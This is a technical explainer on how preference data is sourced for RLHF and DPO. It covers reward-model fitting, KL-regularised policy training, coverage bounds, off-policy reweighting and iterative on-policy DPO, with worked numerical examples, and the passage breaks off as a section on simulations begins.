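# On-policy and off-policy preference data in iterative RLHF, and how the source of responses shapes the reward model

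## How preference data is made, and what on-policy and off-policy mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text and often fails to follow instructions, and RLHF changes which continuations it favours.

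Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. Researchers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". They call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Responses are on-policy if the current version of the policy generated them, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, including older versions of the same model.

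### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. One prompt in its appendix defines "serendipity" as happy chance and ends with an instruction to use the word in a sentence.

Before any preference training, people write good responses to many such prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the base model to imitate them, which produces the starting checkpoint. The developer then samples two responses to the serendipity prompt from this checkpoint. Sampling is random, so the two usually differ. Suppose one is a clean sentence and the other repeats the definition first. A labeller marks the clean sentence as better, and the two responses with that label form one preference pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to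 nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Their judgements were noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers usually start from the starting checkpoint and replace its last layer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the standard formulas. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model:

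$$\Pr[\,y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\,] = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training picks the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

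$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average. A pair in which the chosen response leads by two points adds 0.13 to the loss; if it trails by two points, it adds 2.13. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt counts, so the scores have no natural zero. The average also runs only over responses in $\mathcal{D}$. For a response unlike any of those, the loss puts no direct constraint on the score, and whatever number comes out is extrapolation.

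Finally the developer trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The left term is the average score of responses that the policy generates. The right term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has a log ratio of 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ converts the divergence into reward points. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the responses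 on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The reward-model loss averages over responses in $\mathcal{D}$, while the policy objective averages over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. These two sets of responses can differ, and most disputes about on-policy data stem from that mismatch.

The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. As Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, PPO can use one response for several updates. It filters out responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them.

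A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses, scores them all, and keeps the top one. It doesn't change the policy's parameters, so testing a reward model this way takes little compute. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew 16 responses per prompt and gave every reward model the same 16, so any difference in the results came from the scores.

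### DPO and its implicit reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the policy objective above has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

To get the best policy, multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula impractical to use directly. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

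$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z(x)$ term is identical for both responses, so it cancels. What remains, with the policy in training in place of $\pi_r$, is the score

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

and putting this score into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

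$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$, the implicit reward, in place of $r_\phi$. The DPO-trained policy and its reference are enough to compute the implicit reward for any response, so DPO fits a reward model and a policy in one step. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

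Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. The theorem covers what the policy can represent, not how much it learns from a finite set of pairs. The policy learns differently in DPO than in PPO, since in DPO it generates no text during training and only assigns probabilities to text already in $\mathcal{D}$.

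### Who wrote the responses, who labelled them, and when

A phrase like "GPT-4 data" can mean that GPT-4 wrote the responses or that GPT-4 judged them. Developers choose the source of the responses and the judge separately, and they also choose when to regenerate the responses.

The serendipity prompt illustrates the choice of response source. Ouyang and colleagues print responses to it from a human labeller, base GPT-3 and the finished InstructGPT. Their paper predates GPT-4, so the GPT-4 entry below is invented for illustration.

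| Response source | Response to the serendipity prompt |
|---|---|
| A person | "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." |
| Base model (GPT-3) | Another definition of the word, then the instruction again, three times over; never a sentence of the kind requested |
| Trained policy (InstructGPT) | A restatement of the definition, then a long example about Lori, who moves to a city and stumbles on a marketing job |
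| GPT-4 (invented) | "By pure serendipity, the wrong train took her to the town where she met her business partner." |

The base model's output looks odd only to someone expecting an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3 as predicting how the text would continue on a random web page. A page of vocabulary exercises might well continue the way the base model's output did.

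If InstructGPT is the policy, only the Lori response is on-policy. If the developer were training base GPT-3 instead, the repeated definitions would be on-policy and the Lori response would not. The term describes a response's relation to a particular model, not its quality, but that relation affects what a pair can teach. A pair that sets the human sentence against the base model's repetitions rewards answering the question at all, which InstructGPT already does. Two samples from InstructGPT might differ in whether they restate the definition first, so comparing them could teach the model about a behavior that still varies in its own responses. Only experiments can show whether this makes much practical difference.

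The labeller can be a person, another model, or a crowd. Some of the datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared, for example, take their labels from votes on Reddit and similar sites. The choice of labeller doesn't make the responses more or less on-policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Google's PaLM 2 L matched human preferences 73% of the time on summaries and about 69 to 70% of the time on helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate, although the tasks differ.

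Because the policy changes with each update, samples from the starting checkpoint are on-policy for the first update and off-policy from then on, as Guo and colleagues point out. They also compared the probabilities that GPT-2 Large assigned to its own responses and to PaLM 2 S's responses to the same prompts. It gave PaLM's text much lower probabilities. This is partly true by construction, since sampling favours text to which the sampler gives high probability, and the two models also differ greatly. The gap between a policy and a slightly older version of itself would be smaller.

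### UltraFeedback, the standard off-policy dataset

Much open research on preference training uses one fixed dataset. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and assembled a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They picked four different models at random to respond to each instruction. To vary the behaviour further, they added a principle, such as honesty, to each model's system prompt. They collected 255,864 responses in total.

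GPT-4 then received all four responses to an instruction together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Comparing two responses by their average scores gives a preference pair.

Cui and colleagues included several sizes of the same model family in UltraFeedback so that a reward model would be less likely to use style as a proxy for quality. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA2-Chat write in a similar style but differ in quality. Four different models answer each instruction, so no pair contains two responses from the same model. Guo and colleagues count training as on-policy only if both responses come from the current policy. By that definition, UltraFeedback pairs are not on-policy for any model, including the 17 in the pool.

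Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback produced the highest average benchmark score, 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the starting checkpoint. The datasets also differ in prompts, labellers and size, so this ranking cannot isolate the effect of the source of the responses.

### Two places where "on-policy" applies

RLHF uses responses twice, once to train the reward model and once to train the policy, and either set can be on-policy or off-policy.

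| Method | Responses that train the reward model | Responses that train the policy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model fitted once | Old, from earlier or other models | Fresh, from the current policy |
| PPO with new labelled pairs each round | From the policy at the start of the round | Fresh, from the current policy |
| Offline DPO | No separate reward model; the implicit one fits old pairs | The same old pairs |
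| DPO with labels during training | No separate reward model; the implicit one fits fresh pairs | The same fresh pairs |

InstructGPT falls between the two PPO rows. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can alternate indefinitely between collecting comparisons on the current best policy and retraining, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO-trained ones. So the policy trained on new responses, while the reward model had learned mostly from older ones. In 2024, Guo and colleagues called this mismatch the most common practice in RLHF.

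Tajwar and colleagues class PPO with a fixed reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, because no new human judgements are collected after the reward model is trained. The policy can keep generating new responses, but the reward model still scores them by extrapolating from the original labels.

The last row of the table is the method that Guo and colleagues proposed. At each training step, they sample two responses from the current policy, prompt another language model to pick the better one, and apply a DPO update. In a variant that takes less compute, a reward model picks the better response. The policy's training responses are still on-policy, but the reward model was trained on earlier pairs, so its own training data is again off-policy.

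"Online" and "iterative" overlap in meaning with "on-policy", but they are not synonyms. Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy generates the responses and a labeller judges them during training, while on-policy refers to the responses alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, where on-policy and off-policy depend on which model produced the text, and online and offline usually depend on whether the data keep arriving or stay fixed. "Iterative" only means that the developer repeats the cycle. A developer who gathers new GPT-4 responses every month, has people label them, and retrains on the result is training iteratively on purely off-policy data.

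Whether data is on-policy is also a matter of degree. If a developer samples 50,000 responses from the policy and then makes hundreds of updates on them, only the first update is strictly on-policy. Tajwar and colleagues still count methods that reuse samples this way as on-policy, which seems reasonable as long as the policy has not changed much between samplings.

The source of responses raises two separate questions. The first is whether, with the same labeller and number of labels, a policy improves more by training on its own current responses, regenerated each round, than on a fixed set of responses from people, GPT-4 or an older checkpoint. The second is how well a reward model trained on responses from one source ranks the responses the policy later produces.

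## Theory: what can be learned from a fixed set of responses

The labelled responses differ from those the policy later generates, and the harm this causes depends on the form of the reward model, the source of the labelled responses and the optimiser. An example with only five possible responses separates the effects of these three factors.

### Five levels of detail

Suppose responses to a prompt differ only in their level of detail, from 1 (terse) to 5 (exhaustive), and readers like level 3 best. The true rewards for the five levels are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. A terse source writes every response in the dataset and never goes above level 3. Labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

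The developer fits a linear reward model, whose score is a slope times the level of detail. With enough pairs, the slope comes out at +1 and the predicted probabilities match the true ones for every kind of pair in the data. A test on fresh pairs from the same source would show no error.

The table gives the probabilities for a policy that starts uniform over the five levels and is trained on this score with a KL weight β of 1. They come from the exact solution on which DPO is based.

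| Level of detail | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear model's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Starting policy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy trained on the linear score | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 64% |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 7% | 18% | 50% | 18% | 7% |

The average score rises from 3.0 to about 4.45, while the average true reward falls from 1.8 to about 1.44. Training on the true reward with the same penalty would have raised it to about 2.36. This is a small example of overoptimisation, which researchers have also measured over repeated rounds of training.

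With a verbose source that writes only levels 3 to 5, the slope is −1, the fit is again perfect, and the policy moves toward level 1. If the developer pools equal numbers of pairs from both sources, the slope is 0, every response gets the same score, and the policy does not change. More pairs would not help, because a straight line cannot peak in the middle.

A flexible model with a separate score for each level recovers the peak from the pooled pairs because both sources write responses at level 3, which links the two halves of the scale. If the terse source had stopped at level 2 and the verbose one had started at level 4, no pair would link the halves, and the model could raise or lower all the scores in one half by the same amount without changing its loss.

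The flexible model still can't learn the rewards for levels 4 and 5 from the terse pairs alone. It fits those pairs as well as the line does, but its scores for levels 4 and 5 depend on their initial values. The terse pairs would also look the same if readers always preferred more detail and the true rewards were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, in which case the straight line would be right at every level. The developer has to either collect responses at levels 4 and 5 to find out which case holds or assume an answer.

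### Fitting the reward model to the wrong distribution

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward, as with the straight line above. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what follows. Let $\phi^\circ$ be the parameters that minimise the expected loss on pairs from the starting checkpoint, and $\phi^*$ those that minimise it on pairs from the current policy $\pi$. Then, by definition,

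$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$ is the reward-model loss averaged over the current policy's pairs. Collecting more labels on the old responses brings the developer closer to $\phi^\circ$, which is the wrong target as soon as the policy has moved. A model that could represent the true reward would escape this, provided the data reached every relevant response, because the same parameters would then be best for both distributions. Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift under misspecification. The rule that produces the labels stays the same, the inputs change, and a model that is only approximately right needs a different approximation for the new inputs. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that PPO with a fixed reward model may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited updates.

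Fresh pairs would give the right fit for the current policy, but the benefit is limited. In the five-level example, suppose the developer discards the terse pairs, labels new ones from the policy that puts 64% on level 5, and refits the line. The slope flips from +1 to about −0.56. Retraining from the uniform start then pushes the policy towards level 1, and pairs from that policy give a slope of about +0.30. The slope keeps changing sign and roughly halves in size each round, and the policy ends up uniform again with a true reward of 1.8. No linear score can improve on the uniform policy in this example, so on-policy data can only undo the earlier damage.

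Labels cost money, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old pairs and change how much each one counts. If $\mu$ is the source of the responses, each pair gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)}$$

The weight is the probability that the current policy would have produced this pair, divided by the probability that the source did. The labeller's probabilities cancel because the same labeller would have judged the pair in either case. Averaged over enough pairs, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh on-policy pairs, without new responses or labels. But the developer has to know the probability that the source gave to each response. The developer can easily compute this if the starting checkpoint wrote the responses, but not if people wrote them or if a commercial model wrote them without reporting probabilities.

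The method also requires the source to give some probability to everything the policy writes. The strictly terse source does not, so there is no pair at levels 4 and 5 to reweight. Language models formally meet the requirement, because they assign every string some positive probability, but a small probability also causes problems. Suppose the source writes at levels 1, 2 and 3 with probability 33% each, and at levels 4 and 5 with probability 0.5% each. The fitted slope is still about 0.88, and the trained policy writes at level 5 59% of the time and at level 4 25% of the time. Pairs with one response at each of those two levels would make up 29% of the policy's own pairs but only one in 20,000 of the source's, so each gets a weight of about 5,800. A dataset of 20,000 pairs from the source would contain one such pair on average. Its label would carry nearly a third of the total weight, and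 the labeller has a 27% chance of picking the worse response.

The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same message. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of the reweighted model on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C_\ell\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight, $N$ the number of pairs, $C_\ell$ the largest possible loss on one pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise in $N$ examples. The second term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so if the largest weight grows tenfold, the developer needs a hundred times as many pairs to keep that term the same.

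### Does reweighting work in practice?

Ackermann and colleagues first used the raw weights on a toy problem. The responses were points in a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the bumps. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then stalled. When they refit the reward model with the weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

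They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests. The starting checkpoint generated 278,496 pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them and judged the results. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time after PPO and 73.6% after the corrected method, averaged over three random seeds. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the corrected method raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on the chatbot task. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with the corrected method. The extra fitting raised the training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

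These gains are real and come from unchanged labels, but they are weak evidence for importance weighting itself. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the denominator of the weight with a mixture of 90% source and 10% current policy, and raised the resulting ratio to the power 0.001. The mixture caps the ratio at 10, and 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002, so no pair counted for even half a percent more than in ordinary training. A pair whose raw log ratio was −100 kept about 90% of its weight. In effect, the method slightly discounted pairs that were much less likely under the current policy than under the source.

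It also changed the KL penalty, which after each refit measured distance from the most recent policy instead of the starting checkpoint. In a single-seed ablation, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About 8 of the 12 points gained therefore came without any correction to the reward model. The remaining 4 points are not far above PPO's standard deviation across seeds in the main experiment, which was 2.7 points. Weakening the original penalty also helped PPO, but not enough to match the full method.

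### Coverage, and why DPO needs more of it

The ratio of policy probability to data probability has a name in reinforcement learning theory. The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ under a source $\mu$ is the largest such ratio over all prompts and responses:

$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If the source is uniform over the five levels, the best policy in the table has a coefficient of 2.5, and no policy's coefficient can exceed 5. Under the nearly terse source, the policy that writes 59% of its responses at level 5 has a coefficient of 118. Under the strictly terse source, any policy that ever writes at level 4 or 5 has an infinite coefficient.

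The coefficient $C$ limits how much the reward model's error can grow when the distribution changes. An average over the policy's responses equals an average over the source's responses with each response weighted by at most $C$, so the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's responses is at most $C$ times its error on the source's responses. When $C$ is 118, an error of 0.01 on the source's responses could be as high as 1.18 on the policy's responses.

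In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use coverage to separate DPO from PPO. They apply "online" to methods such as PPO with a reward model fitted once, so no one labels new responses. They assume that the reference policy generated the response pairs. Global coverage means that a single constant bounds the coverage coefficient for every policy. Local coverage requires this bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

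DPO can fail without global coverage, as the five levels show. If the reference policy writes at levels 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each, it never writes at levels 4 or 5. With β at 1, the best policy puts 9%, 24% and 67% on levels 1 to 3. Consider a second policy that halves these probabilities and writes at level 5 the other half of the time. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, and halving lowers both by the same amount, so the two policies have the same loss and the pairs provide no basis for favouring the best one.

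Song and colleagues show that the failure persists even if DPO's implicit reward must be close to the true reward in absolute terms, not just in the differences between responses. In their construction, a root-mean-square error of $e$ allows the policy to put a fraction $1-\exp(-e/\beta)$ of its probability on responses outside the data. For an error of 0.1, that fraction is about 10% at a β of 1 and 63% at a β of 0.1. The reference policy gives those responses zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. A real language model never assigns exactly zero probability, so the penalty is very large rather than infinite.

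PPO is better protected because it samples. Once the policy starts to write at level 5, the sample turns up in training and the KL penalty applies to it. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy can gain at most $2R'$ over the reference, which pays no penalty, so its divergence cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage out to that distance is then enough. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared error of the reward on the data and $J$ for the KL-penalised true reward, the two guarantees are

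$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{PPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

and the local constant is never larger than the global one. The bound on the scores is essential. Without it, the same counterexample would defeat PPO, but developers commonly clip or normalise rewards anyway.

These bounds are too loose to be numerically useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. At least one of them has a probability no higher than the average, about $10^{-470}$, so the global constant is at least about $10^{470}$. The local constant can also be enormous, since a modest KL divergence allows a very high ratio on a rare response. The theorems explain why sampling helps, but they don't show by how much.

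The guarantee for PPO also assumes that the reference policy wrote the data. This matters because the KL penalty protects the policy only if the reward model is accurate near the reference. With the straight-line reward model of slope +1, PPO never reaches level 4 if the terse source is itself the reference policy, so the line's errors do no harm and the average true reward is about 2.58. With the uniform reference, the same reward model and penalty gave 1.44. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so a developer who trains on it is closer to the uniform case, and the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

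Song and colleagues tested part of their explanation with HyPO, which adds a KL term to DPO, estimated from unlabelled samples that the policy generated during training. On Reddit summaries with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the GPT-4-judged win rate rose from 42.2% for DPO to 46.4% for HyPO, and the divergence from the reference fell from 44.9 to 27.1. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. Sampling from the policy therefore has some value even if no one judges the samples. HyPO still fell short of published results for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

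Generalisation can also make up for missing coverage, as it would if readers liked detail without limit. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues drew pairs from only 50 of them. DPO and the online method both raised the probability of the best response, even though it appeared in no pair, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. When they removed the shared features, so that a label on one response carried no information about any other, DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses regardless of their quality. Whether a real reward model generalises well therefore depends on whether its features still track quality outside the data, which coverage does not determine.

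### How coverage improves over rounds

In the work above, coverage is fixed at the start. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) let it change in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They analyse DPO in rounds, where each round samples a new batch of pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and updates the policy on that batch alone. They argue that a better policy generates more informative pairs, which then improve the policy further.

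They measure coverage with features, since ratios over whole responses are so unwieldy. A sampler covers the target policy with coefficient $C$ if, in every direction of the feature space, the target's variance is at most $C$ times the sampler's. Let $r$ be the distance between the current parameters and the target's, and $C(r)$ the worst coverage at that distance. One round then gives, with high probability,

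$$r_{\mathrm{next}}^2 = A\,\frac{C(r)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the batch size and $A$ collects the constants, the number of features and a logarithm. In the worst case $C(r)$ grows like $e^{2r}$.

Suppose $r$ starts at 2 and $A/n$ is 0.02 for each batch, so the coverage coefficient starts at about 55. Over five rounds, the bound on the error falls from 2 to 1.05, 0.40, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.17, levelling off because coverage can barely improve further. If all five batches instead come from the starting policy, the coefficient stays at 55 and the bound falls only to 0.47. Reaching 0.17 this way would take almost 40 batches. With batches a fifth of the size, though, the first round of the iterative process gives a bound of 2.34, worse than the start, and later rounds don't lower it. So each batch has to exceed a threshold size set by the initial coverage.

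The theorem shows that above the threshold, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor that depends on the batch size. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, learning from the initial policy's responses takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO takes on the order of the larger of $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the size of the parameter region and $C$ is now the coverage at distance $R$. The analysis also suggests using larger batches in the first rounds, when coverage is poor, and in the last round, when precision matters.

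The result rests on several assumptions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labeller is exact. If another language model supplies the labels, the policy converges to that model's preferences.
- The policy equals the reference policy multiplied by the exponential of a linear function of known features, and the target has this form too. This excludes misspecification, so the straight-line reward model that swung from one side to the other is outside the theorem.
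- The target policy varies by at least some amount $\lambda$ in every feature direction. The required batch size is proportional to $1/\lambda$.
- Coverage worsens with distance in a regular way. This is a mild condition, because the worst-case bound $e^{2r}$ can stand in for the true curve.

The fixed pairs in the lower bound also come from the initial policy, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy data beats off-policy data in general. Kim and colleagues note that if a different model wrote the pairs, its coverage would replace the initial policy's. A strong model that already writes like the target could start with a much smaller coverage coefficient, which would shrink the advantage of regenerating responses.

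Their experiments closely match this comparison. On Reddit summaries, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for five on-policy rounds and compared it with a control that ran DPO for five passes over the first round's pairs. The on-policy model kept improving, while the control levelled off early and then declined. On general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three on-policy rounds. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's responses on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Three passes over fixed pairs gave 41.3%, better than one on-policy round but worse than two. Fast convergence would produce shrinking gains, but so would many other explanations, so the experiments support the advantage of fresh data more than they support the exponential rate.

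### Responses that the policy never samples

On-policy training compares responses that the policy already produces. If a policy writes a level 3 response once in 10,000 responses, then 1,000 on-policy pairs have an 82% chance of containing none. If none appears, the labels can rank only the other levels, and repeating the round doesn't help unless a level 3 response turns up. Base GPT-3, which answered the serendipity prompt by repeating the definition, would have a similar problem if good sentences were that rare in its output.

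This limit applies to any method that relies on the policy's own samples. Kim and colleagues cite proofs by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that, in the worst case, a learner starting from the reference policy needs roughly as many samples as the target's coverage coefficient, whether it learns online or offline. In the worst-case construction, there are two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely produces the better one. The number of samples grows exponentially as the KL weight falls, because a lower weight allows a target further from the reference policy. The fast convergence described above begins only after the learner has collected this many samples.

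Off-policy responses can make the search unnecessary. One person who writes at level 3 adds responses to the dataset that the policy would need thousands of attempts to find. Kim and colleagues build a theoretical version of this, in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads the responses over all feature directions. The required number of pairs then no longer depends on the initial coverage, and two rounds are enough. But the developer has to know the relevant features, solve an optimisation problem for every prompt to select among them, and obtain responses with the selected features. No one has such a list for open-ended text, so a mixture of human, GPT-4 and on-policy responses is at best a crude substitute.

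Another remedy is active exploration, which favours responses whose value is still uncertain. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) compare the known guarantees in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. For offline training, the error depends on how well the dataset covers the best policy. For online training with active exploration, it depends instead on a property of the whole policy class. In the online protocol they describe, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other may come from a different sampling policy, so the guarantees don't require both responses to be on-policy.

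### How much one pair can teach

Two samples from one policy may also be so similar that labelling them provides little information. In a reward model with a single unknown parameter $\theta$ that multiplies a known feature of the response and has a true value of 1, the gap in reward between two responses equals the gap in the feature. If $p$ is the probability that the labeller picks the better response, the Fisher information in one label is $p(1-p)$ times the squared gap. With many pairs, the variance of the best estimate of $\theta$ is one divided by the total information.

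| Gap in reward | Labeller picks the better one | Information per pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 250 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,100 |

Labels for near-identical pairs are close to coin flips, and it takes some 40,000 such pairs to learn as much as from about 250 pairs with a gap of 3. A pair in which one response is hopeless also provides little information, because its label is predictable. The formula does not depend on the absolute quality of the two responses, so a strong model could learn from pairs of weak responses.

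As the policy narrows, more on-policy pairs fall in the top row of the table. Both responses have the same level of detail in 20% of pairs under the uniform starting policy, and in 32% under the best policy with a β of 1. With β at 0.25, 96% of the best policy's responses are at level 3, and 93% of its pairs have no difference in detail for a labeller to judge. The same problem appears in the convergence theorem through the constant $\lambda$. The variance of a feature is half the mean squared gap between two independent samples, so a target policy with little variation has a small $\lambda$ and needs larger batches.

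The information a pair carries, in this sense, also depends on the reward model. With the straight-line model, a terse pair at levels 1 and 3 carries 0.42 units of information about the slope, nearly the maximum. The developer would quickly become certain that the slope is +1, and the model would give levels 4 and 5 precise but wrong scores.

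## Simulations with a known reward: fresh samples against fixed pairs

A developer with a fixed set of labelled pairs can train the policy on them directly, as offline DPO does, or fit a reward model to them and train the policy on fresh responses that the reward model scores. The fresh responses add no new information from humans, so it isn't obvious that sampling them should help.

In most reinforcement learning, fresh sampling clearly helps. A program learning chess tries a move and gets feedback from the game on whether it worked. An RLHF policy, however, gets only the reward model's prediction, which may be wrong. Song and colleagues' theory favours sampling, but their bounds are too loose to show how much it helps.

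Simulations can measure the difference between fresh samples and fixed pairs. The experimenter treats a large model's preferences as the truth, uses that model to label the pairs and later to evaluate the finished policies, and otherwise keeps it out of training.

### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a detailed simulation of this kind at Google DeepMind. They didn't compare PPO with DPO, since those methods differ in much besides the source of the responses. They used a single loss, identity policy optimisation (IPO), and changed only where the responses came from. IPO is a close relative of DPO:

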